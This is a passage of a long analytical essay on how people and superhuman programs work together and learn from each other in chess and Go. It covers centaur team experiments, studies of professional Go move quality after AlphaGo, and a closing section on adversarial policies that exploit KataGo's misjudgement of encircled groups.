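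Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They strengthened the Stockfish opponent each time so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the weakest network, both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two stronger networks, neither manager helped.

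Something like this is to be expected, because the manager's task is harder when the players are unequal. When they are equal, the manager only has to choose better than chance. When Leela is much stronger, the manager has to pick out the few positions where Maia is right from the many where Maia is weaker. A trained manager also sees few useful examples of such positions, and it loses points when it wrongly chooses Maia. The trained manager got about as much practice as in the equal team, so more training might have recovered part of the gain.

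Even the most unequal team still gained considerably when the oracle chose between its moves, though it seldom chose the weaker player's. When the teammates disagreed, the oracle played the game to the end from each move, with the stronger teammate making the remaining moves against the real opponent, and chose the move that led to the better result. This method is approximate because it follows only one continuation per move, while a complete oracle would also examine every later choice. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a weaker partner can offer a few very valuable moves that are hard to identify.

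The oracle's score may overstate the value of human-like judgement, because the oracle can run the opponent's program in advance and see how it will answer. It will choose a poor move if this particular opponent happens to reply badly, which no manager in a real game could know. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having a second move to try, whether or not that move is human-like. Replacing Maia with a program that makes equally weak but less human moves would test this. If the oracle gained as much from that partner, the gain would have little to do with Maia's resemblance to people.

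The simulations also simplify what centaurs did. Maia imitates a person's moves, but it never gives reasons for them or prompts Leela to analyse further. A real player could take back moves, analyse for minutes, and steer towards positions they understood. On the other hand, the Leela networks played without search and were far weaker than a full engine, so Shoresh and Loewenstein's most unequal team was probably much closer to equal than a person with a modern Stockfish.

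### Programs that choose between programs

Althöfer had never meant the person to stay in the team. He wrote in 1985 that a program should eventually do the choosing, and that he was filling in because he did not yet know what rules it should follow. He had first considered writing a complete chess program, but he did not expect to get far and thought combining existing ones would be easier.

His doctoral student Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, took up the idea. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Clever & Smart*, he built an entry from two rather different versions of Shredder and a control program called the Boss. The Boss received the two proposed moves and data from the searches, made the final choice and managed the clock. In November 2000, *Shredder 5* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2000) announced a commercial version called the "triple brain", which could load any two engines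 and use their search information to decide which evaluated the position better. Automatic choosing was therefore on sale more than four years before ZackS won with Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. Either it did not choose as well as people at the time or few entrants relied on it, and the freestyle reports do not show which.

The 2024 post on Marginal Revolution described choosing between programs as the person's usual job in centaur chess and argued that this choice matters again because modern engines differ so much in design. As evidence that a program now makes the choice, the post cited a passage about a team of AlphaZero players from an article first published in Quanta Magazine (2023). Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, reported the research in *Diversifying AI*.

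They trained ten players within one neural network. The network receives a label along with the position, and plays in a different style for each label. One player's only goal was to win. The other nine received a reward that mixed winning with being different:

reward = λ × (result of the game) + (1 − λ) × (reward for being different)

The second part depends on where a player's pieces tend to stand over many games. Let *d* be the distance between a player's average piece placement and that of its most similar teammate, and ℓ the target distance. The reward for being different is proportional to 1 − (*d*/ℓ)³. It pushes two players apart when they are closer than ℓ, drops to zero at ℓ, and pulls them back together beyond it. This keeps a player from becoming different simply by playing badly. The ten players together played as many training games as the single ordinary AlphaZero they faced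 in the matches.

The matches started from 74 openings that favoured one side. Each player played every opening 500 times as White and 500 times as Black, which makes 74,000 games per player.

| Who played | Score against AlphaZero | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| The best single player | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening by a fixed rule | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| The best player in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

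Choosing among the players gained about 21 Elo points over the best single player, roughly two-thirds of the gain possible with perfect hindsight. The best player overall was not the best in any single opening, so choosing could help in every opening.

The rule compared the players' average scores from the same opening in the other 499 repetitions. Among those within a small margin of the highest average, it picked the player with the lowest, to guard against choosing one who had merely been lucky. Stephen had prepared ZackS in a similar way, from more than 10,000 engine games. DeepMind's researchers had seven times as many games for each player, and anyone could apply their rule.

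In the matches, the program chose a player once, for the opening, and that player then finished the game alone. The passage that Marginal Revolution quotes gives the impression that the program switched to another approach when one got stuck. The researchers tried switching between players within a single search, but it did not work well. For chess puzzles, all ten players analysed the position, and the program then selected one, mainly by how confident each was in its own move.

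On puzzles, too, finding the right move was easier than recognising it, and the selection rule often passed over a solution that at least one of the ten players had found. With the largest search, choosing between players helped most on 200 positions that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because engines got them wrong. On these, the team solved about 9% more than its best single player. On three of the other four sets, the change was less than half a per cent or within the statistical error. In smaller-scale tests, Zahavy and colleagues also found that a team of different players solved more puzzles than its best player did in repeated attempts, as the arithmetic for overlapping errors would suggest.

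These experiments show that a program can do the job Althöfer had done, and can do it when all the players it chooses between are far stronger than any human. They do not show that the program chooses better than a person would, because none of them put a person in its place. In the matches, each player had only about a tenth of a second per move, which would have left a person no time to choose move by move.

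Engines misunderstand some positions altogether, while people can solve most of them, so a human partner might still have seemed necessary there. Researchers collected 53 such positions, including fortresses, in which the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the opponent cannot break through. A version of AlphaZero that searched a million continuations solved under 4% of them. After it practised by playing against itself from those positions, without being shown the answers, it solved 96%. When it was trained on one type of position and tested on another, it solved only about 12%, so practice had fixed the weaknesses that someone had already found but few others.

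## Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go players are not allowed to use programs or other help during tournament games, so their game records show how well people play unaided. If studying with superhuman programs made professionals better, their moves should have improved in the years after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. If nobody resigns, a game lasts about 240 moves.

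### Scoring the openings since 1950

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game (30 by each player). They scored the moves with KataGo, an open-source superhuman program that learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did.

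In each position, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player had really made. The Decision Quality Index measures how much the player lost by not choosing KataGo's move:

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates Black's chance of winning at 55% after its own choice and 52% after the move Black played, that move lowered the chance by three percentage points and has an index of 97. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100, and professionals matched it in about 40% of their moves.

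The researchers took each player's median score for each year and adjusted for changes in who was playing, so that these would not look like changes in quality. Quality stayed almost flat for 66 years, although they had expected gradual improvement, and then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The first ten moves were a small exception, and seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings then but dropped them because they did not see their value.

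Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar change using a different program. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They split the games at February 2017, when Leela became the first superhuman Go program available to the public. Before then, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30%. Move quality improved by 0.123 points per quarter after the release, compared with 0.007 points per quarter before it.

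Neither result has a proper comparison group, because the programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time. Something else that changed in those years could have caused the rise. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) partly answered this objection by comparing Korean professionals who had access to the programs with others who were doing military service. It found a clear improvement only among those with access. A general trend in Korean Go is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the soldiers also had less time to practise.

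### Novel moves

Shin and colleagues wanted to know whether players had improved by trying new ideas. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game in the database. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first differs at move 10 has an index of 50. A higher index means that the players departed from earlier games sooner.

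The index should fall over time even if players stay equally inventive, because each year adds games that later ones could repeat. It fell for decades but rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived.

The researchers then estimated how the quality of a move depended on whether it was novel and whether someone played it before or after the programs arrived:

Decision Quality Index = β₁ × After + β₂ × Novel + β₃ × (After × Novel) + adjustments for the player and the move number

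"After" is 1 for moves from the later period and 0 for earlier ones, and "Novel" is 1 for novel moves and 0 for others. The estimates were β₁ = 0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = 0.515. Adding the coefficients that apply to each kind of move gives its average quality relative to a non-novel move from the earlier period.

| Kind of move | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
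| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Novel compared with ordinary | −0.61 | −0.09 | 0.52 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones, but they started so far behind that they were still about 0.09 points worse. Scientific American correctly reported that novel moves had been weaker before AlphaGo. Some press accounts wrongly said that they then became better than ordinary ones. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract says that novel decisions "became associated with higher decision quality". In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale also misreads the regression as showing a positive correlation between novelty and quality. The remaining gap of 0.09 points is small but probably real, since it is about five standard errors from zero if the estimates for the two periods are roughly independent.

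Novel moves also account for very little of the overall improvement. By this definition a game has only one, or about one move in 60. If that move gained 1.11 points and each of the other 59 gained 0.60, it contributed about 3% of the total. The category of ordinary moves is also misleading, because the regression includes in it every move after the novel one, even though those moves belong to a sequence that nobody had played before. More than half of all novel moves came before move 10, so this affects most of the moves in those games. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement. Players may have checked their new ideas with a program before using them.

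### What the gain is worth over a game

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance that the player would previously have given away.

That is worth roughly one point of territory on the board. Tuesdaybornwhale reports that, on an empty board, a home computer estimates White's chance of winning at 44% with komi of 6.5 and 60% with 7.5. One point is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of an even game.

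Against an opponent who had not improved, the gain would raise a player's chances in an even game from 50% to 68% at most, equivalent to about 130 Elo points. The true effect is probably much smaller, because a program's win rates are based on accurate play for the rest of the game. People make larger mistakes then, and a single mistake can lose more than a point. If both players have improved equally, each still wins half the time.

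The gain looks larger relative to the errors that players used to make. In the sample that Choi and colleagues analysed, the amount professionals lost through errors in the opening fell by almost a third within three years, after decades in which they had hardly improved by Shin and colleagues' measure. Choi and colleagues also found that players made fewer large errors (moves that cut the chance of winning by ten points or more), and that better opening moves were linked to winning more games.

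### Did players just memorise the program's moves?

Players could have raised their scores by memorising the openings the programs played most often, without understanding Go any better. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

Researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose in much the same way, which would not be expected if players had only copied the best moves.

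The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a player could not have memorised the right answer to the whole position.

Another test used replies to unexpected moves. If both players follow KataGo's choices until one plays something else, the opponent can no longer continue a memorised sequence of the program's best moves. These replies improved too.

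The last tests examined whether the rise in novelty came from professionals playing moves that were new in human games but that a program had already shown them at home. The researchers had a program play itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, dated just before superhuman programs arrived, so that a move copied from these games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. It also remained when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

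Tuesdaybornwhale thinks that these tests misunderstand how Go players memorise. Chess players can learn entire positions, but Go players learn joseki, which are standard sequences for a single corner. Early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so a player can answer from memory in each corner even when the whole-board position is new. In a practice game that Tuesdaybornwhale gives as an example, the sequence was new from move 7 according to an online database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

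The same argument weakens the test that removed KataGo's choices. According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early position often has more than ten moves that the program rates almost equally, and strong players know many of them. A professional could memorise the program's third choice, or the first choice of a different program, and the researchers would count it as the player's own. A player may also answer an unexpected move from memory if it was one of these familiar alternatives.

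The tests therefore rule out that professionals memorised whole openings, but not that they memorised corner sequences. Tuesdaybornwhale goes further and concludes that Go programs have had "a minimal impact on human performance". This conclusion depends on whether corner sequences explain the whole improvement, and on what happened later in the game.

### Fewer ways to play a corner

Professionals learned new corner sequences from programs. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first developed. The most popular pattern after 2017 had almost never appeared before then, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The patterns that had been most common quickly went out of use.

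Play in the corners also became much more uniform. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns had together made up 8% to 13% of the total. After programs became available, their share rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

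The best players changed the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players could make better use of the programs' suggestions because the programs don't explain them, and working out why a move is good and how to follow it up takes skill. That is plausible, but stronger players may also have spent more time studying with programs, and the game records can't show which explanation is right.

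This can happen alongside the rise in novelty because players can combine familiar corner patterns into new whole-board sequences. If each of the four corners had only 20 equally common patterns, a game could still combine them in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways, not counting the different orders in which players could start them.

By the same arithmetic, adding 600,000 program moves was a weak test of memorisation. If each program game covered 60 moves, they made up only 10,000 games, far fewer than the possible combinations of memorised corners, so most games in which players used only memorised corners would still have counted as novel.

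Players still have to choose which corner sequence suits the rest of the board and when to break it off. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says this was the main lesson players took from the programs. Programs often leave a standard sequence unfinished because a move elsewhere is worth more. Players who learned to do the same used the patterns more flexibly, even if they had copied them. Tuesdaybornwhale makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game. The average quality of 30 moves cannot show whether a professional's few real decisions improved or only the memorised moves around them.

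Researchers could test whether players have improved beyond memorizing sequences by scoring only the moves played in a corner once play there no longer matches any sequence in the human and program records. Improvement in those moves would be much harder to attribute to memory.

### Later in the game

Tuesdaybornwhale's strongest objection is that the first 60 moves almost never decide a professional game. The critic reads the 2021 study as showing that players did not improve at all after move 60, when the separate parts of the board begin to affect one another. Similarly, the 2023 study stops at move 60 because learning from programs seemed to be concentrated in the first 60 moves.

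Shin, Kim and Kim used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Most of the improvement came in a player's first 50 moves. They counted each player's moves separately, so this covers roughly the first 100 moves of the game, nearly half of the 216-move average in their data. Memorised corner sequences are a poor explanation for better play between moves 60 and 100, since by tuesdaybornwhale's own account positions are more complicated by then.

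The critic's point holds for later moves. From a player's 51st move to the 140th, professionals played about as well after the open-source programs came out as they had before AlphaGo. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, where they cannot prepare with a program. The extra time does not seem to have improved their play there.

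The flat result may still hide some improvement, because these studies measure a mistake by how much it lowers a player's chance of winning. That drop is largest when the game is close. If a player has only a 10% chance of winning, even a terrible move cannot lower it by 15 percentage points. Better openings should leave more games close at move 100, so the same later mistake would now produce a larger drop. Players could therefore have improved in the middle game without their scores rising. Measuring mistakes in points of territory, which KataGo also estimates, would largely avoid this problem.

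Later positions may also have become harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure "tension", or how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times and combined the results into a table of links between the groups and areas. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of that table, and it is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

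Tension stayed fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since levelled off above its pre-2008 level. On this measure, professionals have not kept moving towards the programs' style in recent years. Shin and colleagues' quality scores stop in 2021, so they do not show whether the quality of play has also levelled off.

Higher tension is not evidence of better play, since beginners' games have far more of it than professionals' games do, because beginners start fights everywhere. Even random moves produce more tension than professional play for most of the game. The dates make it doubtful that superhuman programs caused the whole change. Cerioli and colleagues link the rise after 2008 to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them.

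The study helps explain why later moves are hard to improve. When neither side was clearly ahead, people made more errors as the game went on, through the late middlegame. Programs from computer tournaments seemed to make few errors throughout. If professionals now reach more complicated positions than they used to, they might need more skill just to make the same number of mistakes.

### A program as the judge

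Another problem is that all the quality scores use a program to judge players who have studied with programs. Players might score higher because they have learned to favor the same moves as the programs, including mistaken ones. A human move better than KataGo's choice would normally count as an error, unless KataGo rated it higher after it was played. The index therefore cannot show whether professionals ever improve on KataGo's choices.

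Go programs are so much stronger than people that the moves they choose are usually right, so playing more like them should usually make a person better. Studies using Leela Zero and KataGo found similar improvements, which supports this, but both programs learned by playing against themselves and may share some misjudgements.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) applied an earlier version of the measure to a professional match in which a player had cheated with a program. According to tuesdaybornwhale, such measures can tell a cheating expert from an honest one. They therefore detect a program's influence on a player's moves, but they could give the same score to a cheat, a player who has memorised the program's moves and a player who understands them.

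Results against a program would be better evidence, because winning does not depend on a program's evaluation of each move. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. As Black, he placed two stones before White's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse puts this advantage at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

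Morse says another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its games against professionals at the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But the FineArt games are casual and allow one minute per move, while Shin Jinseo had five hours per game. A Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse adds that some features that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games were turned down.

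The second game also showed that memorised moves can help against the program itself. Shin Jinseo chose one of the longest known corner sequences, which filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse explains that KataGo's play made sense only if a human opponent was likely to make a mistake in such a complicated fight. Shin Jinseo had already learned the correct replies from KataGo.

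The match shows that KataGo is still far ahead of professionals. After about nine years in which professionals could study with superhuman programs, the best player in the world won with a head start of about 18 points against a restricted version of KataGo. Nothing in these games suggests that he could improve its choice of moves in an even game. The match cannot show whether professionals have improved since 2016, because no player from before AlphaGo faced KataGo under these conditions.

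The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year and plan to make KataGo stronger for the next one. To measure whether people are improving, the sponsors would also need some games against the 2026 version with the same settings, time limits and handicap.

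## How players learn from programs stronger than they are

Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. But nearly all professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, which makes it hard to see how people learn from a stronger program, or who learns most. Chess offers an earlier case with a better comparison, because for about twelve years players in Western Europe could buy chess computers while players in the Soviet Union could not.

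### Practice against early chess computers

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Chess computers reached Soviet players only from about 1989, because the Soviet Union made no competing product and a Western trade embargo kept out electronics. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference to estimate how much the machines helped players.

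The researchers followed about 20,000 tournament players through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. They compared how Western players' ratings changed once computers were on sale with how Soviet players' ratings changed over the same years, adjusting for age and each player's usual level. From the difference, they estimated that computers raised Western players' ratings by about 11 Elo points, enough to increase a player's expected score against a former equal from 50% to 51.6%.

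The timing suggests that chess computers caused the Western players' gain. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference between Western and Soviet players before 1977. Western players then moved ahead, and the gap closed after Soviet players got computers too. A political or economic change could have produced the same pattern only if it had started and stopped at about the same times.

The estimate of 11 points probably understates the benefit of practicing with a computer. It covers everyone who lived where computers were on sale, including people who never used one. Ratings are also relative, so if Western players improved together and mostly played each other, their ratings would hardly rise. Games between players from the two regions largely avoid this problem. In about 93,000 of these games, access to computers raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Between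 equal players, that would equal about 21 Elo points even if every extra win had replaced a draw rather than a loss.

Players gained mainly when they were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that players learn little from a weaker machine because they can already anticipate its replies. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, and players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. Both findings suggest that the machines were replacing human practice partners.

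Chess computers were not a perfect replacement for human practice opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka looked at games in which the opponent blundered, defined as playing a move among the worst tenth. A blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers, but by only 29.6 points for those with access. The researchers conclude that people who practised against machines did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because a machine never gets tired or loses concentration.

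Players with access to machine practice won more often than those without it, by 7.7 points when the opponent had not blundered and by 4.9 points when the opponent had. The difference between these two gains is small, and it does not mean that machine practice made people worse at punishing mistakes. Part of it may arise because stronger players would have won some of the games with blunders anyway, so the blunder did not change the result.

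### Correction by a superhuman program

An early chess computer gave a single move without explanation. A modern Go program shows three to five good moves, the chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jinseo, who later won the 2026 handicap match against KataGo, on how this changed his training. Players used to replay their games together and discuss which move was the error. He said the programs made this discussion almost meaningless, because the winning chance visibly drops at the bad move. He called a fall from 60% to 40% an error and a fall from 80% to 20% a critical mistake.

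In the openings that Choi and colleagues studied, players made 33.7% fewer large errors (moves that lowered their win probability by ten percentage points or more) after the programs' release, and the largest single drop in a game shrank by 21.9%.

As with the chess computers, Go players seem to have needed a program stronger than themselves to improve. Professionals' moves did not improve after the release in 2015 of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than they were, so extra practice alone does not explain the improvement.

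Go professionals who were under 27 when the first superhuman program became public improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to the programs. The weakest professionals gained somewhat more than the strongest, with improvements of up to 49.3% in the bottom fifth and up to 44.8% in the top tenth. In chess, players stronger than the machine had gained little, but no Go professional was stronger than these programs.

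Younger players also began to beat older ones more often, with their share of wins rising from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% in the next three years. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the programs, since teenagers usually get stronger and players in their fifties usually do not. In Choi and colleagues' regression, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about 19% of it. The rest must have come from later in the game or from something other than the programs.

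### Teaching ideas from AlphaZero

A list of each move's winning chances shows which moves are better but not why. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn the ideas behind a program's moves.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*. Its search also records the line of play it chose and lines it rejected. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible. They required *v* · *z*, the sum of the products of matching entries, to be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Each such *v* was a candidate concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's plan increased. They reversed the condition to find other candidates, for things that a plan avoided.

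To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers tested each candidate concept on an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept it only if that version had not already learned the concept and could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described those concepts just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

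One surviving concept was to provoke a weakness before carrying out a plan. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. White could then give up the queen a few moves later and stand better, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

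Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried about four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried about four new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
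| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Chance alone would produce a change this large in either direction about 2% of the time if the answers were independent, but they were not fully independent because they came from only four people and 13 concepts. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The researchers describe the study as only a proof of concept.

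The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The participants may just have learned to expect strange moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, noted that some grandmasters had mentioned AlphaZero's move but not chosen it. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from taking such moves more seriously rather than from understanding a new idea.

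### Preparing openings for human opponents

Professional chess players use engines to prepare for particular opponents. A player looks for a novelty, a move that nobody has played in a given position in any recorded game, and checks the likely replies with an engine. The player then memorises the analysis and plays the game without help. Correspondence players do similar research, but they can keep using engines during the game.

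*Beware the Centaur's Hooves*, a September 2026 column by the English grandmaster Jon Speelman, describes how novelties found with engines can unsettle even the strongest players. His first example is Caruana's preparation at the Grand Chess Tour final. ChessBase's *GCT Finals* (2026) reports that in a semi-final game at that event, a novelty by Caruana put Wesley So under severe pressure. Caruana still had to win the position himself, and he let So escape with a draw.

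Speelman's column also describes a 1918 game in New York in which Frank Marshall surprised José Raúl Capablanca with a new gambit, an opening that gives up a pawn for an attack. Capablanca worked out the defence at the board and won. Engines have made such surprises much easier to find and check, but the opponent still has to answer them without help during the game.

A person preparing for a human opponent can have a good reason to reject the engine's first choice. Suppose the engine's preferred move gives White an expected score of 55%. Another move gives only 50% if Black finds one difficult reply, but 80% if Black misses it. If *p* is the chance that Black misses the reply, the second move's expected score is

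0.50 + 0.30*p*

This is higher than 55% whenever *p* is greater than one in six. An engine that assumes the best reply will rank the second move lower, but a player who knows the opponent may rightly choose it. The engine's ranking is still correct for play against another engine, because *p* would be close to zero.

Estimating *p* requires knowing the mistakes people make, and Gaessler and Piezunka's results suggest this is harder to learn from machines. People may not always have to make the estimate themselves, because a program such as Maia, which predicts human moves, could estimate how often an opponent would miss the reply.

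### Why better players need not be better partners

In freestyle chess, where players could consult engines during games, a player had to improve on the engine's moves to be useful. Ordinary tournaments forbid this help, so players must choose their own moves however strong engines become. Players have therefore continued to train and prepare with engines, and a stronger engine can make that training and preparation more accurate.

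Gaessler and Piezunka argue that, in general, a machine good enough to stand in for a skilled opponent could in principle replace the person it trains. They therefore expect training with machines to matter most where people want a human to do the task, the law requires one, or human involvement is unavoidable.

A player who gets better at unaided play may still be unable to improve the program's decisions. In the earlier example, a person is right in 70% of two-way decisions and an engine is right in 99%. If training raises the person's accuracy to 80%, how much this helps the team depends on whether the person also learns to make the same mistakes as the engine.

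| Person | Only the person is right, per 100 decisions | Only the engine is right, per 100 decisions | Chooser must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.7 | 29.7 | 97.7% |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.8 | 19.8 | 96.1% |
| 80% accurate, right in 40% of the engine's errors | 0.4 | 19.4 | 98.0% |

If the person's errors are independent of the engine's, raising the person's accuracy by ten points lets them correct the engine in only one more decision per thousand. In the last row, the person improves by the same amount but can correct the engine less often than before training, because they now share more of its errors.

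Players who learn from a program could plausibly pick up its mistakes. Younger Go professionals improved most, and their rate of matching the program's first choice rose about three percentage points more than older players' did. Choi and colleagues also found that professionals' corner play became more uniform. Neither result shows that players picked up the programs' mistakes. The test of the four grandmasters could not detect such mistakes either, because it too counted the program's choice as correct. Testing for them would require positions in which the program is known to be wrong.

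## A weakness in superhuman Go programs that people could exploit

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe a class of Go positions that KataGo regularly misjudged, although it was far stronger than any human player. They trained a second program to steer games into these positions, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to amateurs. A member of the team then learned the method from the program's games and beat top programs without computer help.

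### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attacking program learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had learned by playing itself. The attacker trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

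The attacker started with a random network and would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first matched it against an early version that did not search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further ahead.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, but it relied on a quirk of the rules. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the rules for computer Go, stray enemy stones can prevent a player from scoring an area. KataGo passed while the attacker's stones were still in its territory, and the attacker then passed too and won. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result. They then trained a second attacker, which exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluated the board.

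Training the second attacker used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won every test game when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits (steps of the search) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

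The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS and ranked as a novice. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice himself, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because the attacker would have to rank above KataGo and below novices whom KataGo would easily beat.

### A ring of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's stones join into a ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but does not do so in time.

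In one typical game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move. The team's Go expert thought even someone with a few months' experience might have found it. In such games, KataGo usually rated its chances above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

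David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a cause while posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. In simplified terms, he thinks the network counts a group's liberties by following the stones in each direction until they end. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly, and a ring with four liberties might seem to have twelve.

An experiment in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* fits this explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a position that contained a ring and was winning for Black, but a Go network they had trained gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the network's estimate for White fell to 2%.

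Letting KataGo search further helped but did not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper searches learned to set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

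### Pelrine's games

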